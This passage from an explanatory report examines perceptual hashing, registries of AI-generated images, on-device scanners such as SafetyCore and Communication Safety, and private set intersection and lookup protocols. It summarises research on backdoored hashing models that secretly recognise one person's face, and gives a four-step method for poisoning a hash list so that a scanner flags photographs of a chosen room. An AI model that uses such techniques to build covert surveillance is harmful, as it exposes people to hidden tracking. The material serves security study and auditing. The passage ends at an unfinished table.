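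Some perceptual hashing methods are much easier to forge matches against than others. In the 2026 benchmark, changes of at most 4 brightness levels turned 87% of the pictures into the top match for an unrelated target under ISC21, the winning method in a 2021 copy-detection contest, and 60% under SSCD. For PDQ the figure was only 6%, even with changes of up to 16 levels, which visibly damage the picture. So the methods that recognise edited copies best are also the easiest to forge matches against. PDQ's low figure doesn't prove that it is safe, because the benchmark used simple attacks and Prokos and colleagues had already succeeded against it with a more specialised one.

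According to the security blog Educated Guesswork, Apple had planned to guard against forged matches by keeping the hash list secret, checking each match with a second hash on its server, and having a person look at the pictures before reporting anyone.

These safeguards work less well for AI labels. A secret list keeps attackers from learning which codes to target, but anyone can generate a picture and know that its code is in the registry. A second hash would stop many forgeries but wouldn't help the newspaper, because its photograph really resembles a registered picture under any hash.

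Human review is the weakest of the three. A reviewer can easily see whether a flagged picture shows child abuse, but often can't see whether AI made it. The reviewer would need to compare it with the registered picture, so the provider would have to store pictures as well as codes. Young and colleagues recommend manual review of fingerprint matches and warn that it can raise storage costs significantly. They considered 60 combinations of results from signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints. Twenty gave high confidence, in every case because of the signed metadata, which was sometimes located using a watermark. They see fingerprints as a tool for manual forensics.

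A wrong AI label is less serious than a wrong report of child abuse, especially if only the person checking sees it. Apple similarly argued in 2021 that classifier mistakes in a separate feature, which warned children about nude pictures, did much less harm because no data left the phone automatically or silently. But a label that a platform shows to everyone could discredit the newspaper's photograph just when people need to know about the fire.

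### What the code gives away

A phone that sends a fingerprint still sends some information about the picture. Earlier attacks had reconstructed recognisable images from PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash fingerprints, and the 2026 benchmark measured how much such reconstructions reveal. The researchers trained a program on the fingerprints of 100,000 pictures, then used it to generate thumbnails of 5,000 others from their fingerprints alone. They used each thumbnail to search for its original among the 5,000, where a random guess would succeed 0.02% of the time.

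| Fingerprint | Thumbnails that led to the right picture |
|---|---|
| OpenCLIP (learned, uncompressed) | 1.9% |
| DINOv2-S (learned, uncompressed) | 1.7% |
| PDQ (256 bits) | 0.2% |
| DINOv2-S compressed to 256 bits with a secret key, when the attacker has the key | 0.8% |
| The same, when the attacker doesn't have the key | 0.0% |

These percentages are low, but the thumbnails made from the uncompressed fingerprints showed recognisable colours, layout and types of object. PDQ reveals less, and its thumbnails would rarely identify anyone.

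A more serious leak requires no reconstruction. Anyone with a copy of a picture and a court order could ask the provider which internet addresses had looked up its code, as with the signatures that Google keeps of uploads. This applies even if the picture isn't AI-made or on any list. A private lookup would prevent the leak by hiding the code from the server.

A secret key protects the codes from outsiders but makes them somewhat less accurate. With its key, DINOv2-S recognised 51.9% of edited copies, compared with 61.2% for the uncompressed version. But the key, like a watermark detector's, wouldn't stay secret for long on people's phones. If the provider keeps it on a server, people have to upload either the picture or the unprotected fingerprint, unless the phone and the server compute the code together under encryption.

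### Why a large registry flags real photographs

Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* reports that Apple measured 3 false matches in 100 million photographs when it tested its perceptual hashing system. To be safe, Apple assumed a worse rate of 1 in a million and set a threshold of 30 matches per account. At that rate, even an account with nearly six million innocent photographs would have only about a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching the threshold. AI labels can't rely on a threshold of many matches, because someone checking a label is asking about one picture.

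If the false-match rate of 1 in a million applies to a list of a million entries, the probability *p* that a photograph accidentally matches a given entry is about one in a trillion. The expected number of false matches per photograph against a registry of *N* entries is *Np*, or 0.1 if a provider has registered 100 billion pictures. If false matches are independent, 1 − *e*^(−0.1), or about 9.5%, of genuine photographs would match at least one entry and be flagged as AI.

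The size of this registry is realistic. Google alone has marked 180 billion images and videos, and with a registry of that size the chance would be about 16%. The value of *p* is much less certain, and estimates from the available evidence differ widely.

| Source of the estimate | False matches per pair of pictures | Expected false matches per photograph in a registry of 100 billion |
|---|---|---|
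| The assumption above | 1 in a trillion | 0.1 |
| Apple's test of NeuralHash, if its list had a million entries | 3 in 100 trillion | 0.003 |
| Identical NeuralHash codes in a public image collection | 2 in a trillion | 0.2 |
| Near-matches in PhotoDNA | About 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 400 million | About 10 to 250 |

Apple's result is the most reassuring, but it comes from the company's own test. Open Privacy, a Canadian non-profit, objected that nobody outside Apple knew what was in the 100.5 million test photographs, of which only 500,000 were pornographic. NeuralHash may make more mistakes with some kinds of pictures than others.

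The estimate from a public collection uses ImageNet, a set of about 1.4 million images used to train and test AI. In 2021 Brad Dwyer of the software company Roboflow found two pairs of different ImageNet pictures with identical NeuralHash codes, among roughly a trillion possible pairs. Two cases are too few to give a precise rate, but they make the assumed value of *p* look reasonable.

Leblanc-Albarel (2026) also found exact NeuralHash collisions between unaltered images, and near-matches in PhotoDNA after about 25,000 to 130,000 evaluations, depending on the threshold. If each evaluation hashed a new picture and the search compared every pair, as assumed in the table, a large PhotoDNA registry would be useless at those thresholds because every photograph would match several entries.

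If the bits were as random as coin tosses, two NeuralHash codes would be identical about once in 10^29 pairs. Real codes collide far more often because pictures resemble each other, with many showing a bright sky above dark ground, for example, or a face in the middle.

This also means the false matches aren't independent. One photograph of a sunset could match thousands of entries, while a photograph of a cluttered kitchen matches none. The share of photographs with at least one false match could therefore be well below one in ten, but the mistakes would repeatedly affect the same kinds of picture. An AI registry would probably make this worse, because people generate so many sunsets and portraits.

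A stricter threshold reduces false matches but misses more copies. To keep the chance of a false match below 1% with 100 billion entries, *p* would have to be at most one in 10 trillion. The benchmark had too few pictures to measure rates anywhere near that low. When the threshold was tightened from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million, the share of edited copies that DINOv2-S recognised fell from 61.2% to 57.1%. Reaching one in 10 trillion would take five more tenfold reductions. NeuralHash has no threshold to tighten, since it already requires identical codes.

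The researchers also tried a second check on each match, which compares fine details of the submitted picture with the stored original. It did not recognise more copies at the same rate of false matches, because most of the remaining mistakes were near-copies whose details also matched. It also requires the provider to keep the originals.

Deleting old entries improves both accuracy and privacy. If a provider makes 100 billion pictures a year and keeps each fingerprint for 30 days, the registry holds about 8 billion entries, and under the original assumption fewer than 1% of real photographs would match one. The provider would no longer recognise older pictures, but a fake picture of an event such as a school fire does most of its damage in the first few days.

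The scale problem disappears if the phone doesn't have to search the registry. When a watermark identifies one entry, as in C2PA's lookups, the phone compares the picture's fingerprint with that entry alone, so the chance of an accidental match is *p* instead of *Np*. But this works only if the watermark has survived, and the main appeal of a registry was that it could recognise copies that had lost their watermarks.

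## Experiments on hidden functions in on-device scanners

A check that runs on the user's phone, which companies often call private for that reason, spares the user from uploading the picture. But the phone may still send the result to somebody else, and the software may look for more than the phone's owner knows. Apple and Google already ship scanners that, by their account, keep the result on the phone. Researchers have also built experimental scanners that seem to work normally but secretly pick out one person's face or photographs of one room.

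### Scanners that warn only the user

Apple's Communication Safety uses a classifier on a child's device to check photos and videos for nudity, gore and violence. If it flags something, the software warns the child and suggests ways to get help. Apple receives neither the pictures nor any notice that they were flagged. If a parent has set a passcode, a child under 13 can't open a flagged picture until the parent enters the passcode, so the parent may find out, but only if the child asks.

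Apple's first design, from August 2021, ran the check on the child's device in the same way, but if parents had turned the feature on, Apple would have notified them each time a child under 13 went ahead and viewed or sent a flagged picture. According to MacRumors, the released version notifies no one but the child. Abelson and colleagues warn that such alerts could reveal to parents that a child is gay before the child has come out to them, or reveal to abusers that their partners are sending nude pictures to other people.

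Android's counterpart is Sensitive Content Warnings in Google Messages, which blurs pictures that may contain nudity and warns people who try to send or forward them. The warnings are optional for adults and on by default for under-18s, Android Authority reports. A separate system service, SafetyCore, classifies the images. According to Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore*, it examines content only when an app requests it, and it sends neither the content nor the results to Google's servers.

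Many people learned of SafetyCore by finding it on their phones. According to heise online's *Android System SafetyCore*, Google introduced it in October 2024 and started installing it that year, but the warnings that depended on it arrived only gradually in 2025. Google's announcement of the warnings had not mentioned a separate app. Malwarebytes' *Android happy to check your nudes before you forward them* (2025) describes users' "surprise and outrage" at a service that was missing from the usual list of running apps and had permission to do almost anything on the device. In a statement to The Hacker News (*Android SafetyCore*, 2025), Google said that users were in control and that SafetyCore worked only through features they could choose to enable.

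The Malwarebytes article objected that Google was looking at pictures in encrypted chats. Google says its software scanned the pictures without the company seeing them. The anger is still understandable, because Google installed the scanner without notice and most owners had no way to test that claim. Other apps can also use SafetyCore. Android Authority found signs in app code that Google may extend the nudity check to Android's photo picker, the window where people choose pictures to share with any app.

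### Where the check runs and where the result goes

| Check | Where it runs | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector website | Google's server | The user and Google |
| Content Credentials in Google Messages | The phone | The user |
| Communication Safety as released | The phone | The child |
| Communication Safety as first designed | The phone | The child, and parents of under-13s |
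| Client-side scanning for illegal images | The phone | The user's service provider, and possibly the police |

Four of these five checks are "on-device", but they have very different consequences. *When PETs misbehave* (2023), an analysis of privacy-enhancing technologies, points out that client-side scanning prevents a mass flow of private messages to the police but still notifies them when there is a match.

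A hidden function becomes valuable when a scanner sends its results to someone else. China required a program called Green Dam on all PCs sold in the country from 2009. Abelson and colleagues recount that its promoters advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong", a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities. A hidden function would be harder to recognise in a neural network, which contains millions of numbers instead of a readable list of forbidden phrases.

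### A scanner that recognises one person

In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) tested whether someone could hide face recognition in a system that scans phones for known illegal images. They assumed that the attacker supplies the hashing model, perhaps under a government mandate, can add a few illegal-looking pictures to the list of known images, and receives the pictures that match.

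The researchers started from the design of a model by Shuhei Yokoo that had won Facebook's 2021 contest for finding copied images. Like NeuralHash, it learns to give similar codes only to copies of the same picture. They made an exception for one chosen person, training the model to treat 100 photographs of that person as copies of each other. They trained it to give different codes to all photographs of other people, even two of the same person, so that it wouldn't learn to recognise faces in general. Each model took about 30 hours to train on two graphics processors.

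They did this for ten people and compared the results with those of ten ordinary models. The table gives the median for each group.

| | Ordinary model | Model with the hidden function |
|---|---|---|
| Edited copies recognised | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| New photographs of the chosen person flagged | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| False matches per million photographs of other people | 5.7 | 82.7 |

The hidden function barely reduced the model's performance at its official job. A stricter matching threshold lowered the share of new photographs it flagged only to 65.5%. With 50 training photographs instead of 100, the model still flagged 54% of new ones, and a single model trained on all ten people flagged 51%.

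The scanner flags the person only if the list contains a code near that of the person's photographs, and a single entry was usually enough. To hide the entry, the researchers altered an unrelated picture so that it had the right code but looked almost the same. They used photographs of dogs in place of illegal images. In a real list, the altered picture would itself be illegal, so a reviewer would see only one more illegal picture.

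Jain and colleagues then considered who might notice the hidden function. A company that counted matches would see nothing odd, because the complete system wrongly flagged about 2,800 pictures per million with or without it. The model's internal activity looked similar for pictures with and without faces. An auditor who had photographs of the target could expose the function easily, but would have to know who the target was. If it could be anyone in the world, an auditor who tested photographs of 10,000 random people would have about a 1 in 800,000 chance of including the right person.

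False matches don't protect the target much either. Jain and colleagues estimate that the main encrypted services carry 4.5 billion images a day. If every image showed a face, the scanner would wrongly flag about 370,000 of them a day. An agency that received the flagged images could run an ordinary face-recognition program on them to find the target.

PDQ and other conventional hashes offer some protection because nobody trains them. The researchers think hiding a function in one would be harder but still possible, for instance by training a network and then shrinking it into a simpler algorithm.

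### A scanner that watches a room

An attacker can also leave the model alone and change only the list. Hooda, Labunets and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Analyses of the Physical Surveillance Risks in Client-Side Content Scanning*, tried to turn a scanner into a camera that works whenever somebody takes a photograph in a particular place. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker collects pictures of the place, generates variations from other angles, and computes the code of each.
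2. A clustering program finds 1,000 codes that together lie close to as many of the pictures' codes as possible.
3. The attacker alters 1,000 illegal-looking pictures slightly so that they have codes near these.
4. The attacker submits the altered pictures to the organisation that keeps the list.

The attacker may not even have to visit. Hotels and estate agents publish 3D tours that show a room from every side.

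The researchers built a list of 500,000 codes, using ordinary pictures in place of illegal ones. The codes added for the attack made up 0.2% of the list. They tested the attack with other people's Instagram photographs of four tourist sights and with their own recordings of two rooms. They used PDQ and SSCD-Hash, a 256-bit code based on the learned copy detector SSCD.

| Place | Photographs flagged with SSCD-Hash | With PDQ |
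|---|---|---|
| Leaning Tower of Pisa | 30% | 13% |
| Lennon Wall, Prague | 20% | 20% |
| Stonehenge | 25% | 26% |
| Pyramids of Giza | 21% | 23% |
| Room 1 | 45% | 18% |
| Room 2 | 77% | 42% |
| Average | 36.2% | 23.7% |

With SSCD-Hash, the attack worked better on rooms than on sights, probably because the attacker had about 45,000 pictures of each room and only a few hundred of each sight. It worked less well on portraits, and when somebody changed the lighting or moved the furniture. When a person filled a quarter of the frame, the share of flagged pictures fell from 65% to 22%, and it reached zero when the person filled more than about 35%.

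The matching rule in this experiment was loose. It wrongly flagged 0.2% of ordinary pictures, which at 4.5 billion images a day would mean nine million false flags, far more than anyone could review. Apple's 2021 plan, which it later withdrew, counted only identical codes as matches. Hooda and colleagues acknowledge that a much stricter threshold would defend against the attack, but they found that the scanner would then recognise far fewer illegal pictures that had been moderately edited. The share would fall from about 40% to 2% for SSCD-Hash and from about 30% to 15% for PDQ.

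The attack may be easier for a company to notice than the researchers suggest. On 10 million photographs of places, the tampered list raised the false match rate from 0.412% to 0.474% with SSCD-Hash and from 0.218% to 0.267% with PDQ. The researchers call this increase minimal, but it means 15% more false matches with SSCD-Hash and 22% more with PDQ, and a company that tracked its match rate closely might investigate.

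Hooda and colleagues argue that an attacker would rather tamper with the list of abuse images than with the model. Anyone can extract a model from a phone and study it, and an update might erase the hidden function. The list is secret, its codes are unreadable, and its keepers rarely delete entries. Hooda and colleagues are probably right about the list, but the experiment with faces showed that extracting a model doesn't reveal whom it recognises.

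A registry of AI-generated pictures would be even easier to tamper with, because nobody would examine its entries and the attacker wouldn't need to disguise them as anything illegal. The attacker would only need to upload photographs of a room to an image generator, ask for small changes and let the provider register the results. A thousand extra entries would go unnoticed in a registry of 100 billion. If phones reported their matches to a platform or the police, they would also report genuine photographs of the room.

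### What an outsider can check

Publishing a program's source code lets other people read what it does, but they still need to know that the program on the phone came from that code. With a reproducible build, anyone can build the app from the published code and confirm that the result is identical, byte for byte, to the one that people install. Even then, people reading the code may miss hidden functions. Abelson and colleagues retell a story in which an elite team at the US National Security Agency failed to find traps that an expert had hidden in fewer than 3,000 lines.

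A public log of released versions addresses a different worry, that a company or an intruder might give one person a doctored copy of an app. Google publishes such logs for its system services, including SafetyCore. Each entry contains the hash of an official release, and the log combines all the hashes into one signed value, so nobody can remove an old entry without detection. Google cites a mistaken test entry, number 39, which it can't delete. If the hash of the SafetyCore copy on a phone isn't in the log, something is wrong, even if the copy has a valid signature.

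Google started its Android Binary Transparency logs with the Pixel operating system in 2021 and extended them to its apps in May 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). In Help Net Security's *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks*, a Google representative said the company was still working on including other developers' apps.

Google's help page says that the logs "verify the claims made about this separate Android package", meaning SafetyCore, but a log entry can't confirm that SafetyCore keeps its results on the phone or that its classifier looks only for nudity. Google's *Android Mainline Modules Transparency*, which covers a related log, claims only that a hash belongs to a particular official version. If Google released a version of SafetyCore with a hidden function, it would still appear in the log as official.

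Researchers can test where results go by watching a phone's network traffic. If the phone contacts a server every time it classifies a picture, they will see the connection even if they can't read its contents. But a result can be as small as a single "yes", which an app could store and send the next day with its routine traffic. A function that responds to only one person's face would send nothing during a test that didn't include that person. The test also has to cover the app that requested the check, because SafetyCore returns the result to that app. Apple lets other developers use its nudity check, so their apps receive the result too.

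None of these methods reveals what a neural network responds to. Abelson and colleagues say that auditors would need the training data and people able to test the model as an adversary would. Giving auditors child abuse images requires a special legal exemption. A company could more easily publish the training data for an AI-image classifier, because those pictures are lawful. Auditors could then look for odd groups, such as 100 photographs of the same person, but they would also have to establish that the company had trained the model on the published pictures and no others. Retraining the model would help, although the result would rarely match the original exactly.

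### Metadata readers and forensic classifiers

Suppose the neighbour's app has two ways to check the school picture on the phone. One reads the picture's Content Credentials, and the other uses a forensic classifier to estimate whether the picture is AI-made.

Anyone can audit a metadata reader by writing a second one from the published standard and giving both the same files. The standard largely determines the right answer, so any disagreement points to a bug, a different trust list or a hidden function. Users can also switch to a reader from another organisation.

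The classifier has no published rule to compare its results against. Even classifiers without hidden functions make mistakes and often disagree with each other. If a classifier had a hidden function that flagged every photograph of a certain opposition politician as AI-made, each false flag would look like an ordinary error. An auditor would have to collect many photographs of that politician and compare the error rate with the rate for other people, and a model update could then make the audit out of date.

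If only the neighbour sees the answer, neither the face attack nor the room attack works as surveillance, because the attacker has to receive the flagged pictures. The hidden function could still do harm by persuading people that real photographs of the politician are fake. A later update could also start sending the results to a server. The company would then learn who had received marked AI pictures if the scanner used the metadata reader, and if it used the classifier, the company could also learn who had received pictures of anyone or anything that its makers had trained it to recognise.

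## Private set intersection and private lookup

A phone can't hold a large registry of AI fingerprints, since 100 billion PDQ codes fill 3.2 terabytes. If the phone sends a picture's fingerprint to the provider instead, the provider can record who checked which picture. Cryptographic protocols let the phone and the provider's server check for a match together, without the provider learning the fingerprint or the phone getting a readable copy of the registry.

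### A toy example

Private set intersection (PSI) finds the items that two lists share and conceals the others. Its simplest version works because raising a number to one power and then another gives the same result in either order. All the arithmetic below is modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. For example, four to the third power is 64, which leaves a remainder of 18.

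Suppose the provider's registry holds two pictures, encoded as 4 and 9, and the neighbour's picture of the burning school is also encoded as 4. The provider picks 5 as its secret number, and the phone picks 3.

1. The provider raises each entry to the power of 5 and gives the phone the resulting table of blinded entries, 12 and 8.
2. The phone raises its own 4 to the power of 3 and sends the result, 18.
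3. The provider raises 18 to the power of 5 and returns 3.
4. The phone raises 3 to the power of 4, which removes its own secret, and gets 12.
5. The phone finds 12 in the table, so the picture is in the registry.

Raising to the power of 4 undoes raising to the power of 3 because the powers of these numbers repeat every 11 steps, and 3 × 4 is 12, one more than 11. The phone is left with 4 to the power of 5, the same value the provider got when it blinded its own entry. If the neighbour's picture had come out as 16, the phone would have got 6, which isn't in the table.

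The provider sees only the number 18, which doesn't help it guess the picture because every possible picture has some secret that would produce 18. For example, nine raised to the power of 10 also gives 18. The phone could find the provider's secret by trying all ten possibilities, but real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a feasible way to find it.

A private lookup is a protocol in which the user checks a single item and only the user gets the answer. Google's *Private Set Membership* describes one. Google hashes every item in its set with a secret key and sorts the results into buckets by their first few characters. The device blinds its query with its own key, as in step 2, and works with one bucket instead of the whole set. Google (2021) combines this with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

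### How Apple's protocol worked

Apple's 2021 plan to detect known child abuse images among photographs being uploaded to iCloud used a more elaborate kind of PSI. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes a protocol in which only Apple learns the results. If users could see them, they could work out what was on the secret list by adding test pictures and watching for matches.

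Apple blinds the code of every listed image with a secret number and puts the results in a table, where each code has two possible slots. It fills the empty slots with random values that look the same as the blinded codes. Every iPhone receives the same table in a software update, and no phone can read it.

Before uploading a photograph to iCloud, the phone computes its NeuralHash code and looks up the two slots where that code would be. For each slot, it mixes the code with fresh random numbers and sends the result to Apple. It then mixes the slot's contents with the same random numbers to make an encryption key, which it doesn't send. Apple can work out this key only if the slot holds the photograph's code.

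The toy example shows why. Apple's secret is again 5, so it publishes 2⁵ = 9. The slot contains 12, the blinded form of 4. The phone has a photograph with the code 4 and picks the random numbers 3 and 2. It sends 4³ × 2² = 3 and makes the key 12³ × 9² = 13. Apple computes 3⁵ = 13, so it has the key. If the photograph's code were 16, the phone would send 8, and Apple would compute 16 instead of the key, 13. The phone does the same steps in both cases and can't tell whether the photograph matched.

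The phone uses these keys to lock a "safety voucher", which goes to Apple with the photograph. The voucher contains a small copy of the photograph, which the phone has also encrypted with a key for the whole account, and a share of that account key. The shares come from Shamir's secret sharing, which relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. If the secret is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, finding it takes two points on the line, and one point alone gives no information about it. Curves that need more points allow higher thresholds. Apple couldn't see any of the small copies if there were fewer matches than its planned threshold of 30.

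Without a further measure, Apple would still know which photographs had matched, because it could open the outer layer of their vouchers. To prevent this, the phone replaces some vouchers with dummies that open in the same way but contain no usable share. Apple can't tell these synthetic matches from real ones until the number of real matches passes the threshold. After that, a mathematical test separates them.

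Apple concluded that its servers couldn't count an account's matches below the threshold. Open Privacy's *A Closer Look at Fuzzy Threshold PSI (ftPSI-AD)* argues that Apple's paper never quantifies the uncertainty that synthetic matches create or explains how the phone chooses them. The criticism is fair, since a few synthetic matches would hide very little in an account with 25 real ones.

### The one-in-a-trillion claim

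Apple promised that its threshold would keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. Given its safety margins, which allowed for photo libraries larger than any that existed, that figure holds if false matches are accidental and independent of one another.

But photographs in one library often aren't independent. Suppose someone takes 30 nearly identical pictures of a sleeping cat. NeuralHash is designed to give such pictures the same code, so if one matches the list by accident, many of the others probably will too. Under Apple's assumption of one false match per million photographs, the risk from that set of pictures is closer to one in a million than one in a trillion.

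Bhowmick and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which two copies of one image with different identifiers would count twice towards the threshold. They leave it to a mechanism outside the protocol, which they don't describe. The accuracy of the claim therefore depends partly on a mechanism Apple didn't publish. A second hash and a human reviewer would probably have cleared the cat's owner, but the reviewer would have seen the pictures.

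### What the proofs establish

Bhowmick and colleagues prove that a user who tampers with the phone learns only the size of Apple's list, and that Apple, even if it cheats, learns only what the protocol is meant to give it. The proofs make the standard assumption that the Decision Diffie-Hellman problem is hard, and they treat one hash function as if it were perfectly random. The cryptographer Mihir Bellare reached the same conclusions in a separate analysis of the protocol's core.

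However, the list determines what the protocol is meant to give Apple. If Apple listed a picture that mocks a president, the proofs would still hold and Apple would receive the matching photographs. Educated Guesswork makes the same point, saying that the listed items are "just images" to the system.

Apple could even enlarge the list secretly. It is supposed to fill the empty slots with random values, but it could choose values there that match additional pictures. Bhowmick and colleagues note that an outsider who knew both the list and the table could certify that Apple had built the table correctly. Apple preferred safeguards outside the cryptography:

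- Apple would include a code only if child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions had submitted it independently.
- It would publish a hash of the whole encrypted table, which users could compare with the one on their phones.
- Auditors could check on Apple's premises that the table contained only codes on which the organisations agreed.

These safeguards would have made it hard to give one person a special list or to add a picture at one government's request. They would protect less against the room attack by Hooda and colleagues, since the attacker could submit the same altered pictures to organisations in two countries. An auditor who confirms that a code came from both organisations doesn't learn what the image shows. Abelson and colleagues object that users still couldn't predict or audit what the system searched for.

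The proofs also don't cover the accuracy of the hash. In the paper, a "false positive" means a photograph whose code isn't on the list, so an innocent photograph that shares a code with a listed image doesn't count as one. A proof about one version of the software also doesn't apply to later versions. Apple could change the list, the threshold or the kinds of file it checked in an ordinary update, although researchers who inspected the code might notice.

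### Letting outsiders verify the list

In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) add three kinds of check that outsiders can make without seeing the list:

1. Outside groups can certify that they approve the whole set of hashes.
2. The service can prove that a particular lawful picture isn't in the set.
3. Users eventually find out if one of their pictures matched by mistake.

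Someone who suspects that a scanner has a hidden function for recognising their face might use the second check to ask for proof that several of their own photographs aren't in the set. Scheffler and colleagues say that technology alone can't settle whether people should trust the list or the software.

The checks suit a registry of AI pictures less well. No outside group could meaningfully approve 100 billion entries that nobody has looked at. A newspaper could ask a provider to prove that the newspaper's real photograph of a fire isn't in the registry, but the provider couldn't prove this if the registry held an AI-edited near-copy.

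### Why Apple's design doesn't suit AI labels

With its protocol, Apple wanted to learn about illegal pictures while keeping the results from users, some of whom might be criminals. An AI label, by contrast, is meant to inform the person looking at the picture, and the provider does not need to know who that person is.

Like Apple's system, most of the proposals for encrypted services that gained attention in 2021 keep matches from users. *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication* (Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2021) describes interactive protocols that do this. *Techniques for detecting known illegal material in end-to-end encrypted communications*, a set of IETF slides, compares what the service learns under each. The last row adds the toy example.

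| Protocol | What the service learns |
|---|---|
| Kulshrestha and Mayer, exact | Whether the user's picture has a code on the list |
| Kulshrestha and Mayer, approximate | Whether its code is close to one on the list |
| Apple, basic version | The small copies of all matching photographs |
| Apple, with a threshold | The number of matches, and the small copies only above the threshold |
| Apple, with synthetic matches | The same, but with a blurred number below the threshold |
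| Private lookup | Only that somebody made a query |

Apple's match threshold is a second obstacle, because a label concerns a single picture. If the protocol acted on a single match, it would lose its main protection against false matches. At Apple's assumed rate of one false match in a million, the 4.5 billion images that people send each day on the main encrypted services would cause about 4,500 false reports a day.

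If Apple's protocol were adapted so that Apple told the phone the result, Apple would know the result too. Swapping the roles, so that the phone publishes a blinded table containing one picture and the provider sends the vouchers, would let only the phone learn the answer. But the provider would have to send a voucher for every entry in the registry. Even at 100 bytes each, 100 billion vouchers would come to 10 terabytes.

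Apple's design would suit a platform that wanted to find accounts sending AI pictures in bulk, since it could set a threshold and ignore people who had sent only a few. But the platform would have to scan private messages, which none of the marking laws requires. PSI that reveals matches to a company also makes sense when the user wants the company to know. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) proposes it for people who report intimate pictures of themselves. The platforms would learn which reported pictures they were hosting, while the codes of the other reported pictures would stay confidential.

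Scheffler and Mayer (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 119 papers, distinguish two levels of privacy for checks on encrypted messages. A check has "full client privacy" if neither the service nor anyone else learns anything new, and "partial client privacy" if the service can read messages in one class, such as those that match a list. In the papers they surveyed, checks for spam and malware almost always had full client privacy, because they protect the recipient. Proposals on child safety were divided. AI labels also protect the recipient, so they belong with the spam and malware checks.

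Scheffler and Mayer also consider a system incompatible with end-to-end encryption if it sends a hash of every message to the service, because the service could then search for any picture it chose, such as a political meme. This is a problem for the EU's Code of Practice, which encourages providers to request only a derivative of the content. A fingerprint is such a derivative, and a messaging app that automatically sent one for every picture would lose much of the privacy that encryption provides.

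Full client privacy can also be temporary. Scheffler and Mayer warn that a small change could make the software start reporting the results. In *Increasing Adversarial Uncertainty to Scale Private Similarity Testing*, Hua, Namavari and colleagues (2021) accept the risk but point out that activists could at least detect such a change.

### Private lookup in use

Password checks are probably the most familiar private lookups. Have I Been Pwned, a database of leaked passwords, receives only the first five characters of a password's hash. It returns every leaked hash that starts with them, and the user's computer looks for a full match. This uses very few resources, but it reveals the five characters to the service, and only about one password in a million has a hash that starts with them.

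Google's Password Checkup, released in 2019, added a blinding step like the one in the toy example. Google divided about 4 billion leaked usernames and passwords into 65,536 buckets, so each lookup involved about 61,000 entries. Lucy Li and colleagues showed the same year that revealing part of a password's hash makes the password much easier to guess, because an attacker can skip every common password whose hash doesn't match that part. One remedy is to choose the bucket from the username, which is less secret.

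A picture has no username, so its bucket has to come from its content, and the choice of bucket always reveals something about the picture. Hua and colleagues measured how much it reveals, using 1.2 million Twitter posts and retweets in place of private messages. When the phone sent a coarse 16-bit version of the PDQ code, a server could determine with near certainty whether people had a particular popular picture.

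In their alternative, the phone picks nine of the 256 bits at random, flips each with a probability of 5%, and sends them to the server. The server returns every code that differs from those bits in at most three places. The phone then finds the real match itself, or the phone and server run a cryptographic protocol on the returned codes. An attacker who guessed that somebody had the popular picture would now be wrong more than half the time.

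An attacker who is right 40% of the time has still learned a lot, because only 0.2% of the posts contained the picture. Rare pictures are safer. Nine noisy bits can make a picture a few hundred times as likely, but if only one person in a million has it, it is still an improbable guess. Hua and colleagues focus mainly on single queries, though, and a phone that checked the same picture several times could reveal more.

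Apple's Live Caller ID Lookup, which arrived with iOS 18 in 2024, avoids the leak from buckets by using private information retrieval (PIR), a way to fetch a database entry without revealing which one. Suppose a database contains 7, 2 and 9, and the phone wants the second entry. The phone sends encrypted versions of 0, 1 and 0. The server multiplies each entry by the corresponding encrypted number and adds the results, 7×0 + 2×1 + 9×0, without decrypting anything. It returns an encrypted 2, which only the phone can read.

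When a call comes in, the iPhone uses this method to look up the number with a caller-identification company. The company provides the name or a spam warning without learning who is calling. A relay hides the phone's internet address, and anonymous tokens show that the phone is allowed to use the service. The method puts a heavy load on the server, which has to process every entry for each query, because skipping one would reveal that the phone hadn't requested it.

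Enhanced Visual Search, also from Apple, comes closest to what a fingerprint lookup would need, since it searches for similar pictures rather than identical codes. The iPhone looks for a possible landmark in a photograph, turns that part into a list of numbers and encrypts them. Apple's server compares the encrypted numbers with those of known landmarks and returns encrypted candidates, and the phone picks the best match. To limit the work, the phone tells the server which group of landmarks to search. It also adds fake queries and sends everything through a relay, so that Apple can't tell which user is searching which group.

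Apple turned the feature on by default. At the end of December 2024, the developer Jeff Johnson drew attention to it and objected that Apple was sending data derived from people's photographs without asking them. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, complained that he found out only after it was running on people's phones. Another developer, Michael Tsai, argued that it was in one way less private than the abandoned plan to scan for abuse images, because it also covered photographs that people never uploaded to iCloud.

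If the software works as Apple describes, the company learned nothing about the photographs and people could turn the feature off, but users had to take that on trust. The technology also does not obtain users' consent. A chat app that privately looked up every incoming picture would face the same objection, and people could reasonably ask why it needed to contact a server about their family photographs. The lookup would be much easier to defend if it ran only when the neighbour tapped a button.

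### What a registry of billions would cost

Early protocols for pictures were slow. According to Hua and colleagues, a query with Kulshrestha and Mayer's protocol took 27.5 seconds for a list of about a million images, even though both sides ran on one workstation. The protocol also missed almost 17% of slightly altered images. Kulshrestha and Mayer called their designs practical for phones, but Hua and colleagues considered them too slow. They are too slow for a label that should appear when someone opens a picture.

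With the nine-bit method, a check against 8 million images took less than half a second. But the server still has to send 9.3% of the list on average, or about 25 megabytes for 8 million PDQ codes, which would take much longer on a weak mobile connection.

Neither method could handle a registry of 100 billion fingerprints, but PIR could with a lot of computation. YPIR, which Samir Menon and David Wu published in 2024, can process about 12 gigabytes a second on one processor core. The last row of the table is based on that speed, and the other rows scale up the figures above in proportion.

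| Method | Work per lookup with 100 billion PDQ codes | Can it find edited copies? |
|---|---|---|
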